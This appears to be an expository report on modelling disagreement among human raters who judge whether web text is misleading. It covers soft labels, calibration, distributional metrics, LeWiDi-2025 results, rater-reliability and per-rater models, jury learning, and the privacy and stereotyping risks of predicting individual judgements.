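A training set can therefore work with few raters per page. If 1,000 similar pages have one rater each and 400 of those raters answer yes, the best prediction for such pages is still 0.4, provided the model doesn't memorise the individual answers. But in a test set, one answer is very weak evidence of whether 0.4 was a good prediction for a particular page. So it seems sensible to spend the training budget mainly on more pages, and to have many raters label each test page.

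Cook and colleagues compared training on soft labels with training on single labels, using their posts about Ukraine. A 550-million-parameter model had about the same macro-F1 with both (0.691 with soft labels and 0.699 with single labels), but soft labels reduced its expected calibration error from 0.151 to 0.071. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A larger Llama model had similar results, with an F1 of 0.730 against 0.738 and a drop in calibration error from 0.116 to 0.093. The test set contained only posts on which two raters had agreed with reasonable confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well either model predicted disagreement.

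Soft labels also preserve raters' mistakes. To reduce the influence of these mistakes, Cook and colleagues gave more weight to raters who agreed with other raters and with their own earlier answers. With soft labels and these weights, F1 rose to 0.740 for the smaller model and 0.756 for Llama, though only the smaller model's gain over ordinary single-label training was statistically significant. The method is risky for misleading text, because an informed rater on a panel of mostly general readers would receive a low weight. Weighting raters only by agreement with their own earlier answers would avoid this.

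Temperature scaling takes less work than retraining a model on soft labels. A developer trains on majority labels as usual, then divides the model's raw score, or logit, by a constant T before converting it to a probability. Suppose the model gives the burglary page a probability of 0.02. The logit is log(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9. Dividing by T = 4 gives −0.97, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a small sample of pages with several raters each.

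This corrects general overconfidence, but it can't teach the model which pages raters disagree on. If the model had given 0.02 to a page that every rater called fair, that page would also move to 0.27. No positive T can move a prediction across 0.5. When Glockner and colleagues adjusted the confidence of a model trained on single labels, they closed less than a third of the gap between it and a model trained on raters' distributions.

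### Comparing predicted and observed shares

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts shares. Predictions of 0 and 0.4 for the burglary page both give the correct majority label, so they score the same. A prediction of 0.51 counts as wrong, although it is much closer than 0 to the raters' share of 0.4. Comparing predictions with individual answers doesn't help, because a model that always outputs "not misleading" matches six of the ten raters, the most that any single answer can match.

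Researchers compare the model's predicted distribution directly with the distribution of the raters' labels. For example, a model might predict 0.1 misleading and 0.9 not misleading when the raters' shares were 0.4 and 0.6.

Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences, |0.1 − 0.4| + |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.6. Total variation distance is half of this, 0.3, which is the share of probability the model put on the wrong label. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) also uses a soft Brier score, the sum of the squared differences, which here is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18.

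None of these measures accounts for the order of points on a scale. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 6, the four raters who called the burglary page misleading would have chosen 5 and the other six would have chosen 1. One model puts 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 4, while another puts 0.6 on 1 and 0.4 on 2. Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.8, although the first model was much closer. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains Wasserstein distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Matching the raters' distribution requires moving 0.4 by one point for the first model and by three points for the second, so their Wasserstein distances are 0.4 and 1.2.

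Cross-entropy can also serve as a metric, and was the main one in a 2023 competition on learning from disagreement. But Leonardelli and colleagues cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance suit two-label tasks better. For example, a perfect prediction for the burglary page scores 0.67, whereas a perfect prediction for a unanimous page scores 0. Predictions of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.4, but they score 0.98 and 0.87. A prediction of exactly 0 gives an infinite loss, so one confident error can ruin the average score of an otherwise good set of predictions.

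*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reports a best cross-entropy of 0.185 on a dataset of abusive language and 0.472 on a dataset of offensive tweets. These scores are hard to compare because raters were unanimous on 86% of items in the first dataset but only 42% in the second, so even perfect predictions would have scored worse on the tweets. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the score that perfect predictions would get on each dataset.

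However, Manhattan distance has a weakness of its own when panels are small. If 10% of an audience would call a page misleading, there is a 59% chance that none of five raters will. A model that correctly predicts 0.1 would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.24 from the observed shares, while a model that predicts 0 would average 0.20. A developer who used this measure to choose between models could therefore pick one whose predictions leave out minority judgments. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score don't have this problem, since both are lowest on average when the model predicts the true share, however many raters there are. The Brier score is also never infinite, so it seems the best of these measures for yes-or-no judgments from small panels.

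A model can also score well on contested items without learning anything about them, by predicting about 0.5 everywhere, because the raters' shares on those items are close to 0.5. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated premises, points out this problem. It therefore also checks whether the model ranks contested items above those on which raters agree, and whether its probabilities match the votes across the whole dataset.

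Another option is to use entropy, which is highest for an even split, to compare the model's uncertainty with the raters' disagreement. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) uses this measure alongside total variation. Entropy alone would be misleading, because a model that predicted 0.6 for the burglary page would match the raters' entropy exactly but have the two labels reversed.

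### LeWiDi-2025

LeWiDi (Learning With Disagreements) is a series of competitions for systems that model rater disagreement. The third edition, in 2025, used four datasets:

| Dataset | What raters judged | Answers | Items | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | Whether a reply to a social media post is ironic, in nine languages | Yes or no | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average |
| CSC | How sarcastic a response is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
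| Par | How closely two questions paraphrase each other | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VEN | Whether a statement follows from a context | Entailment, neutral or contradiction, with more than one allowed | 500 | 4 |

VEN consists of the first-round labels from the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, so it still includes labels that annotators later withdrew as mistakes.

In Task A, systems predicted the distribution of answers for each item. The organisers scored these predictions by Manhattan distance for MP and VEN, and by Wasserstein distance for CSC and Par, where raters answered on a scale. In Task B, systems predicted each rater's answer. The score was the error rate for MP and VEN, and the average gap between predicted and actual answers, as a fraction of the scale's length, for CSC and Par.

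One of the two simple baselines made random predictions. The other gave every item the most frequent distribution in the training data for Task A, or the most frequent label for Task B. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. The organisers ranked them by their average position across the datasets, treating systems as tied when a statistical test found no significant difference.

Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won both tasks, with an average position of 1.5 in each. Another system, twinhter, did better on the two small datasets. Lower scores are better:

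| Dataset and task | Random | Most frequent | Opt-ICL | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP, distribution | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.422 (Opt-ICL) |
| CSC, distribution | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.746 (Opt-ICL) |
| Par, distribution | 3.350 | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 (twinhter) |
| VEN, distribution | 0.676 | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 (twinhter) |
| MP, individual raters | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 (Opt-ICL) |
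| CSC, individual raters | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 (Opt-ICL) |
| Par, individual raters | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 (twinhter) |
| VEN, individual raters | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 (twinhter) |

Par and VEN had only 50 test items each, so we should be cautious about small differences there. On Par's distribution task, for example, Opt-ICL and twinhter were statistically tied for first.

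Opt-ICL uses Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter language model from Google. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on more than 40 other datasets, many of which involve human variation, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's answer to a new item, they gave the model as many of that rater's earlier answers as fitted into 3,000 tokens, about 16 answers for MP and 29 for CSC. They averaged the predictions for an item's raters to get its soft label.

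They also tested what each part of the system contributed. With only one earlier answer from each rater, the distance on Par rose from 1.20 to 2.27, and on CSC from 0.746 to 0.851. Without training on the competition data, the distance on CSC rose to 0.963. Removing raters' demographic details made almost no difference. The original Gemma model, with neither kind of extra training, scored 0.507 on MP, barely better than the baseline's 0.518.

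For CSC and VEN, Sorensen and Choi got better results on development data by mixing the averaged probabilities with the model's single best guess for each rater, which makes the distributions more extreme. The small panels may partly explain the improvement, since Manhattan distance favours extreme predictions when there are few raters, and Wasserstein distance can too. More extreme distributions would also improve the results if the averaged probabilities were too cautious.

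DeMeVa came second in both tasks. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten earlier answers from each rater without training it further. Choosing examples that reflected how often the rater used each label worked better on CSC, but slightly worse on MP, than choosing examples similar to the new item. Adding raters' written explanations to the examples reduced the distance on Par from 1.25 to 1.12 and on VEN from 0.44 to 0.38.

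The other strong systems used smaller models. Twinhter trained a BERT-based model on pairs of a text and a rater, along with any background information about the rater. It also used the explanations available for Par and VEN. PromotionGo, which used no information about raters, entered only the distribution task on MP, where its score of 0.428 was statistically tied with Opt-ICL's. The team trained several models on a loss that matched Manhattan distance, enlarged the training data by translating it, and averaged the models' predictions. On VEN, the team Uncertain (Mis)Takes scored 0.308, a statistical tie with Twinhter. It generated 128 explanations per item with a language model, grouped those that entailed one another, and used the spread across groups as a sign of ambiguity.

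Information about raters therefore helped on some datasets, but systems didn't always need it to predict a good distribution. Two systems that used it, NLP-ResTeam and LPI-RIT, did worse than the most-frequent baseline on MP, with distances of 0.551 and 0.540. Opt-ICL was also the only system to beat that baseline significantly at predicting individual raters on MP.

A score of 0.422 is hard to judge because the panels are small. If 40% of an audience would call a reply ironic and five people rate it, a model that predicts exactly 0.4 will still have an average Manhattan distance of 0.33 from their answers. Some of the remaining error on MP is therefore chance variation that no system could predict. The amount depends on the true shares, which five raters per item can't establish.

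### How far the four tasks resemble judgments of misleadingness

Irony and sarcasm resemble misleading text because readers must work out what a writer conveys beyond the words. Ignatev and colleagues found that models often predicted unanimity on irony and sarcasm items that looked straightforward but divided raters. In one item, a post recalled old coins and the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply asked, "How old are you?" Most raters thought the reply was ironic. A similar model might treat the burglary page as an ordinary statistic and miss what readers infer from it.

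But raters can usually judge irony from the exchange itself and what they know about how people talk, without having to find out what happened to burglary in a town. In CSC, the people who wrote the responses also rated how sarcastic their responses were, so researchers can compare those ratings with readers' judgments. For misleading text, a writer's account of what they meant cannot replace evidence.

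Paraphrase is a more distant comparison, though judging whether two texts convey the same thing would help with headlines that leave a different impression from their articles. Inference is the closest of the four, since raters could judge whether what a page implies follows from its wording. But these judgments don't measure how many readers draw that conclusion on their own.

All four datasets contain raters' verdicts, so a system built the same way for misleading text would learn what share of raters call a text misleading, not what share of people it misleads.

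Missing evidence would limit how accurately either share can be predicted. Suppose half of the pages that say burglaries "rose 50 per cent" are about towns with a handful of burglaries, and these pages have a verdict share of 0.4. The other half are about cities with hundreds of burglaries and have a share of 0. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups, the prediction with the lowest cross-entropy is 0.2 for every page, which is wrong for all of them.

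## Predicting how particular raters and audiences would judge

A verdict share of 0.4 for the burglary page does not show who objected to it. Two kinds of model also use the raters' identities. One assumes that each page has one right answer and estimates how reliable each rater is. The other predicts how a particular rater or group would judge a new page.

### One hidden label and an error table for each rater

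A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known model of the trusting kind in 1979, and Xu and Jurgens describe it as the foundation of many later ones. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each rater j has an error table π_j, in which π_j(z, y) is the probability that the rater answers y when the true label is z. If raters make their mistakes independently, the probability of all the answers to page i is

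P(answers to page i) = Σ_z p(z) × Π_j π_j(z, y_ij)

Here p(z) is the share of pages whose true label is z, the sum runs over the possible labels, and the product runs over the raters of that page.

Since the true labels and the error tables are both unknown, the procedure alternates between estimating each. It usually starts from the majority labels and compares each rater's answers with them to fill in the error tables. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each page, giving more weight to accurate raters. It repeats these two steps until the numbers stop changing. The model needs an identifier for each rater, several raters per page and many pages per rater. It doesn't use the text or any background information.

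This works well against carelessness. Someone who clicks at random has the same answer rates whatever the true label is, so their answers stop affecting the result. But it works badly when a minority of raters know something the others don't. Suppose the ten raters of the burglary page judge 30 pages in total, and the informed rater who answered no about burglary agrees with the general readers on every page.

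| Pages | Four informed raters | Other six raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 plainly misleading | Each says yes to 9 | Each says yes to 9 |
| 10 fair | Each says yes to 1 | Each says yes to 1 |
| 10 like the burglary page | All say yes to every page | All say no to every page |

Suppose also that no two raters slip on the same page. The majority labels are then "misleading" for 10 pages and "not misleading" for 20. Against these labels, each of the four informed raters gives a false alarm on 11 of the 20 "not misleading" pages, a rate of 0.55, while the rate for each of the other six is 0.05. All ten raters recognise misleading pages at a rate of 0.9.

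The next step uses these rates to reconsider the burglary page:

- misleading: 1/3 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.0000002
- not misleading: 2/3 × 0.55⁴ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.045

The probability that the page is misleading is estimated at about 1 in 200,000, although four in ten raters said it was misleading. The estimates barely change after that.

The four informed raters also lose influence over all the other pages. A yes from one of the six general readers multiplies the odds that a page is misleading by 0.9/0.05, or 18, while a yes from an informed rater multiplies them by only 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6. If all four informed raters say yes, the odds rise about sevenfold, less than they do when a single general reader says yes.

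If the procedure started from the informed raters' labels, it would reach a different solution, in which the ten disputed pages are misleading and the other six raters each missed 11 of the 20 misleading pages. But the majority's solution gives the whole set of answers a higher probability, because it implies 40 errors on the disputed pages instead of 60. Someone would have to look up the burglary counts to find out which solution is right, because the answers alone can't show it.

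The model does not account for the informed raters' agreement with one another on all ten disputed pages, which would be very unlikely if they were making independent mistakes.

### One label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, make use of that kind of clue. Their model keeps the idea of a true label but allows a different one for each group of raters. T_ik is the label of page i for group k. A rater j in that group gives the group's label with probability θ_j, which is the rater's competence, and otherwise answers from a personal habit ξ_j that has nothing to do with the page:

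P(rater j answers a) = θ_j × [1 if a = T_ik, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

The procedure estimates the group labels, competences and habits together. Besides the answers, it needs to know which group each rater belongs to.

Suppose every rater of the burglary page has a competence of 0.9 and otherwise picks yes or no at random. Each rater then gives the group's label 95% of the time. The informed group's four yes answers and one no have a probability of about 0.04 (0.95⁴ × 0.05) if the group's label is "misleading", and about 0.000006 if it is "not misleading". The model therefore labels the page misleading for informed readers and, with similar confidence, not misleading for general readers. It also treats the fifth informed rater's answer as a lapse, although that rater may have taken the page to imply something milder. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more internally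 than the model allows.

A test of NUTMEG used synthetic data with a known true label for each group. The data had 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five answers each. The test varied how often the two groups really disagreed. As real disagreement increased, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related models stayed accurate for the larger group but became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups, though it was less accurate for the smaller one.

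It also estimated the raters' competence more accurately. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, the most similar of the older models. Ivey and colleagues point out that someone using an older model could mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones. The four informed raters above could be misjudged in this way.

Getting a small group's labels right takes a lot of data. Five answers per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the smaller group's labels when that group made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. This is partly because many items then have no rater from the small group, so assigning a few informed raters to every page seems better than enlarging the panel at random. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement between groups when there was hardly any. Developers should therefore be careful about treating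 a few group differences as real in a corpus where raters agree on most pages.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with raters grouped by gender, age, race or education. They trained classifiers to predict how each group in a new set of raters would answer. For politeness, classifiers trained on labels cleaned with NUTMEG predicted better than those trained on majority labels, MACE labels or the raw answers. For offensiveness, NUTMEG made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that the groups did not differ systematically on that task.

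NUTMEG can also fail if the developer chooses the wrong groups. Suppose the ten raters of the burglary page are five men and five women, and the four who answered yes are two men and two women. If the developer groups the raters by gender, each group has two yes answers and three noes. NUTMEG would probably label the page "not misleading" for both groups and treat the informed raters' answers as noise, as Dawid–Skene did.

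One way round this is to group raters by their answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters by how much they agree and trains on the clusters, which takes fewer models than training one for each rater. The method outperformed both majority-vote and individual-rater models across several subjective datasets. On the 30 pages above, the four informed raters would form an obvious cluster without anyone asking what they knew. But the clustering wouldn't show why they agreed, so a developer would have to find out whether the cluster reflected knowledge or politics, as with the viewpoint factor in Community Notes.

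### A prediction for each rater

Other models do without groups and predict each rater separately. In the simplest version, all raters share a text encoder f, a language model that turns page x_i into a list of numbers h_i. Each rater j then has a small output layer W_j of their own:

p_j(y | x_i) = softmax(W_j h_i), where h_i = f(x_i)

The softmax function turns the layer's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the encoder and the output layers together, using for each rater only the pages that rater labelled. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports that this design matched or beat its baselines on seven subjective tasks. The spread of the separate predictions also matched disagreement among the raters better than the usual estimates of a model's uncertainty did.

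Every rater needs enough labels to train an output layer, which is a problem with crowd workers who each label a few dozen items. A model can instead learn a vector e_j for each rater, which is a short list of numbers that summarises how the rater answers, and combine it with the text through one shared function φ:

p(y | x_i, j) = softmax(φ(h_i, e_j))

Raters who answer alike get similar vectors, so the model can use one rater's labels to help predict another's. According to Xu and Jurgens, this lets the approach work for thousands of raters with few labels each. In both versions, a new rater has to label some pages before the model can predict that rater's labels on others.

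Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, compared these designs on judgments of arguments. In one dataset, five people rated how concrete German comments on traffic planning were. In the other, five people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premise (validity) and whether it added anything new (novelty). One of the five had labelled nearly every training item for these two tasks, and another only about 85 of some 740. The scores are macro-F1, calculated for each rater and then averaged:

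| Model | Concreteness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Separate model for each rater | 54.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 |
| Shared encoder, output layer for each rater | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Shared encoder, vector for each rater | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Separate encoder and vector for each rater | 57.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |

The model that combined rater vectors with a shared encoder did best, or tied for best, on all three tasks. But Heinisch and colleagues found that it predicted almost the same label for every rater of an item. It had learned to choose labels that more of the raters agreed with, but had learned little about how the raters differed. A developer who looked only at the average score would therefore pick a model that is nearly useless for predicting disagreement.

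Heinisch and colleagues illustrate this with a comment that read, in translation, "bike lane blocked by cars". Two raters found it highly concrete, two gave it the middle rating, and one gave it the lowest. The model with the shared encoder predicted the middle rating for all five. The model with separate encoders predicted four of the five ratings correctly, including the two highest. Heinisch and colleagues suggest that people who know the area may have a particular blocked lane in mind, which would make those raters similar to the informed raters of the burglary page. This is only one example, chosen to show the contrast. Separate encoders also require a whole language model per rater, which is feasible for five raters but not for thousands.

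Missing evidence also limits these models. A model that sees only a page's wording can learn that informed raters are wary of percentages without counts, but it cannot determine whether they would object to a particular page, because that depends on counts the page leaves out.

### Choosing the panel

Once a model can predict individual raters, a developer can ask how a panel that never met would have voted. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this. It combines a text vector h_i, a rater vector e_j and vectors g_j for the groups the rater belongs to, and predicts the rater's score:

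ŷ_ij = F(h_i, e_j, g_j)

The developer then sets the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries of that kind at random from the raters in the dataset, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of these averages:

verdict on page i = median over juries t of [(1/n) × Σ_{j in jury t} ŷ_ij]

Here n is the number of seats. For yes-or-no questions, each jury takes a majority vote instead. The median protects the verdict against a few badly predicted raters, though not against errors that affect most of them. The share of juries that reach the same verdict shows how much the verdict depends on which raters were drawn. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

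Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Most people in the pool had labelled little more than the minimum of 20 comments. The dataset had to include every characteristic a developer might want to choose jurors by. The system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on aggregated labels.

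The researchers then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The proportion of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset's own panels, and switching to them changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of panel affects the classifications, but not that the new ones were better, since there is no independent fact about toxicity to check them against.

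The burglary page shows how much the seats can decide. Suppose the system predicts that 80% of informed raters in a large pool would call the page misleading, and that no general reader would. A jury of 12 needs seven votes:

| Informed jurors out of 12 | Juries that vote "misleading" |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 12 | 98% |

Gordon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a majority label also depends on who was in the room, and the developer usually doesn't notice. For toxicity, deciding who should sit on the jury is a question of values. It is less so for the misled share, where a developer wants to know what a page's actual readers conclude. The seats should then match the readership as closely as possible, and the model should learn from what raters believed after reading, not from their verdicts. The prediction for audience g is the average over the raters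 who represent it:

predicted misled share = (1/n) × Σ_{j in g} (predicted probability that rater j draws the unsupported conclusion)

### Which attributes to record

These methods, except those that rely only on past answers, need someone to decide which facts about raters to collect. Four kinds seem relevant to misleading text: knowledge of the topic, familiarity with the genre, political identity and demographics.

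Topic knowledge has the most direct effect, since a reader who knows the counts can't easily be misled about them. But it is awkward to record because it varies by page as well as by rater. Someone who knows one town's crime figures may know nothing about the next town's, or about granola bars. A developer would have to ask raters what they know about each topic, preferably after they have judged the page, since a question about burglary counts would alert a general reader to what the page leaves out.

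Familiarity with a genre includes knowing that advertisers choose their comparisons carefully, or that "significant" has a technical meaning in a medical report. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators, who did not know how people there use it. Genre familiarity is easier to record than topic knowledge because it carries over from page to page.

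Political identity matters mainly for pages on contested subjects, and it can change a rater's verdict without changing what they think the page implies. Demographics probably matter least, and mostly as a rough guide to what someone knows: older people, for instance, may be more likely to have lived in the town for a long time. Researchers have still studied demographics far more, partly because the data already exist. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested gender, age, race and education because these were the attributes all its datasets shared.

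### What background has been able to predict

Demographics have mostly been poor predictors of how individual raters judge. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added layers shared by raters of the same demographic group to a model with a separate output for each rater. This did not significantly improve its predictions on toxic content. *Beyond Demographics* reports that training large language models with raters' demographics also brought no significant gain, while training on each rater's own labels helped by a relatively large margin. This is also a reason to be cautious about asking a language model to answer as a person with particular demographics would.

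Orlikowski and colleagues explain their result by the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's judgment from a group average. Suppose that 40% of women and 30% of men would call a page misleading. The best guess for any one woman or man is still "no". With equal numbers of women and men, gender accounts for only about 1% of the variance in individual answers.

Raters' knowledge of the town would predict their answers much better. On the burglary page, 80% of informed raters and no general readers answer yes, so the same calculation gives about 67%. Even then, a developer who inferred each rater's answer from their group would be wrong about the informed rater who answered no.

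The fallacy concerns predictions about individuals. If a developer wants to know what share of women are misled, the average for women is the right quantity, even if it reveals little about any one woman. Weak results for individual prediction therefore don't show that group averages are useless, though a difference of ten percentage points between groups may be too small to justify separate scores.

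In a study of political images, Sirotkina used a classifier to predict whether two groups would rate each image similarly or one would like it substantially more. Its accuracy on the harder of these two outcomes was 68.7% for Democrats and Republicans and 78.9% for liberals and conservatives, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was 82.0% for Democratic and Republican women, so the political difference was not just a gender difference. For the 13 demographic comparisons, accuracy was only 50% to 58%.

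Much of the problem was that the measured gaps were unreliable. Sirotkina split the respondents at random into two halves and calculated the gaps between groups in each half. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74 for party but only 0.20 for gender and 0.27 for age. An image typically had about 30 Democrats and 30 Republicans, but in the age comparison each group could have as few as seven to ten people. The direction of the gender gap also depended on the topic. Women gave the higher ratings to 76% of the gun images, and men to 78% of the LGBTQ+ images, so a model that pooled all topics was learning from contradictory examples.

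Sirotkina then added a second model, which learned from about 93,000 individual ratings how respondents' attributes interacted with the content of the images. Accuracy rose to 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education. So demographics had some effect, but detecting it took far more data than a dataset with five raters per page would provide. It is unclear whether party would predict what people infer from a text as well as it predicts which images they like.

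People's past writing can reveal more than their demographics do. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) uses 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. It also uses millions of other comments by these users. The study sorts comments in which users revealed something about themselves into four types, and tests how much up to five comments of each type help a model predict a user's verdict on a new dispute.

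| What the model knew about the user | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| Attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Experiences | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five comments most similar to the dispute | 71.4% | 62.6 |

Demographics were the most useful of the four types, but hardly better than five random comments. The category was broader than the usual survey questions because it included statements of identity, such as being an omnivore, and the model used these more than age or gender. The five comments closest in topic to the dispute worked best, and three-quarters of such comments fell into none of the four types. Using 30 similar comments instead of five lowered the F1 to 59.2, presumably because the additional ones were less relevant.

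Even the best accuracy is unimpressive. About 70% of verdicts were "not in the wrong", so a model that always gave that answer would score about 70%. But that model's macro-F1 would be only about 41, so the models tested had learned something. The result fits the idea that what people have said or done about a topic predicts their judgments better than who they are in general. For the burglary page, a rater's earlier answers about crime statistics would probably be more useful than their age.

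A developer can collect such answers deliberately. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values, such as humility and tradition. In a pilot study, 51 people had rated the same 30 posts, and the researchers used those ratings to find 25 questions that captured most of the ways raters differed, which everyone in the main study then answered. A model combined each person's answers with a predicted consensus rating to estimate how that person would rate a new post.

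Two people's ratings of the same post had an average rank correlation of 0.20. The consensus prediction had a correlation of 0.29 with individual ratings, and personalising it raised this to 0.33. Most of the improvement over asking another person therefore came from predicting the consensus. Personalisation helped men more than women and Republicans more than Democrats. For misleading text, the calibration questions could be short pages that leave out a count, a date or a comparison. The answers would show which raters notice such gaps, without questions about their background.

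### The raters who are hardest to predict

The raters who matter most here are those who see something the others miss. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict such raters' judgements as well as everyone else's. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. These included simple averages, models with a separate output for each rater, and recommender systems like those that predict film ratings, but not jury learning or NUTMEG.

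The researchers gave each rater a disagreement score, which is the share of the other raters who answered differently on a text, averaged over all the texts the rater labelled. On the burglary page, where four raters said yes and six said no, each yes rater disagrees with six of the other nine (0.67) and each no rater with four of the other nine (0.44). The researchers used a regression to relate this score, and the number of labels each rater had given, to the size of that rater's prediction error. They compared raters only within the same dataset and algorithm, and adjusted for how many test answers each rater had.

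Algorithms were worse at predicting raters who disagreed more. For each standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 times the squared range of the scale (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 10, this would add 2.5 to the mean squared error. The result held when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithms and when they varied the mix of datasets. The number of labels a rater had given made no significant difference.

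We should expect some of this from any model that relies on what raters have in common. If a model predicts 0.4 for everyone on the burglary page, its squared error is 0.36 for those who said yes and 0.16 for those who said no. Carelessness may also explain part of it, since a rater who answers at random will disagree with the others and be impossible to predict. The study can't separate careless raters from consistent dissenters, and only poor predictions for the dissenters would be a loss.

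A good average can hide this failure. On the 30 pages rated earlier, a model that always predicted the majority label would correctly predict 80% of all the answers, including 93% of those from the six raters in the majority but only 60% of those from the four informed raters. On the ten pages like the burglary one, it would get every informed rater's answer wrong, although their objections were the reason for predicting raters separately. Developers should therefore report errors for each audience group on the disputed pages alone. As a partial precedent, Heinisch and colleagues report the best-predicted and worst-predicted rater for each model as well as the average.

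Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models could put more effort into guidelines that increase agreement. For misleading text, such guidelines could improve the score by removing informed raters' objections from the data. They would make sense for disagreements caused by unclear instructions, but not for those that arise because the informed raters know the counts.

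Collecting more labels from the same dissenters may not help much either, because the number of labels had no clear effect. But the study is correlational and did not test what happens when a rater adds or withdraws labels. Ivey and colleagues' synthetic results suggest that the money would be better spent on recruiting more people from the small group, because a model can then detect that several raters dissent in the same way.

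### Privacy and stereotyping

Predicting a particular person's judgements requires keeping records about them. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lead researchers to collect more personal data, which they would have to store responsibly. Lowmanstone and colleagues think that people who share fewer ratings would probably not get noticeably worse predictions. Withholding ratings may therefore do little to stop a model from predicting someone's opinions.

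Henderson and colleagues warn that such models could help someone present a conflict in the way that provokes the most opposition from a chosen group. The same danger applies to misleading text, because a model that predicts which readers the burglary page will alarm could also help a writer to alarm them. Henderson and colleagues also discourage using predictions in place of consulting the people concerned.

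Using a group label to predict a person's judgement risks stereotyping them. Gordon and colleagues try to limit this risk by predicting individual jurors and showing where each one falls within the range of their group. For the burglary page, recording what raters know about the topic would reduce both the risk of stereotyping and the need for sensitive data. Whether someone follows local crime figures is less sensitive than their race or religion, and it bears more directly on how they read the page.

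## Language models in place of a panel of readers

Scoring a corpus requires a judgment on every page, and people can't read that many. At a page a minute for 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 8,000 years to read a billion pages. Developers therefore have language models rate the pages, as FineWeb-Edu's team did.

A developer who wants a distribution of judgments needs these models to stand in for many different readers. How well they do this depends partly on the method the developer uses to get the distribution.

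### Four sources of a distribution

The most direct source is the probability that a model gives each answer option. A developer asks whether the burglary page is misleading, offers "yes" and "no" as answers, and reads how probable each one is as the model's next word. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* to test how models interpret implied meaning. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because a model may favour an option because of its position. The averaged probabilities measure how strongly one model leans towards an answer, given one wording of the question.

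Another source is repeated sampling, in which the developer asks the same model the same question many times and counts the answers. If the model answers straight away, the counts estimate its probability of giving each answer, but less precisely than reading that probability directly, since five runs can only give multiples of 0.2. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.7, which turns a probability of 0.2 into about 0.12 and so understates minority answers. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the counts also reflect how much that reasoning varies from run to run.

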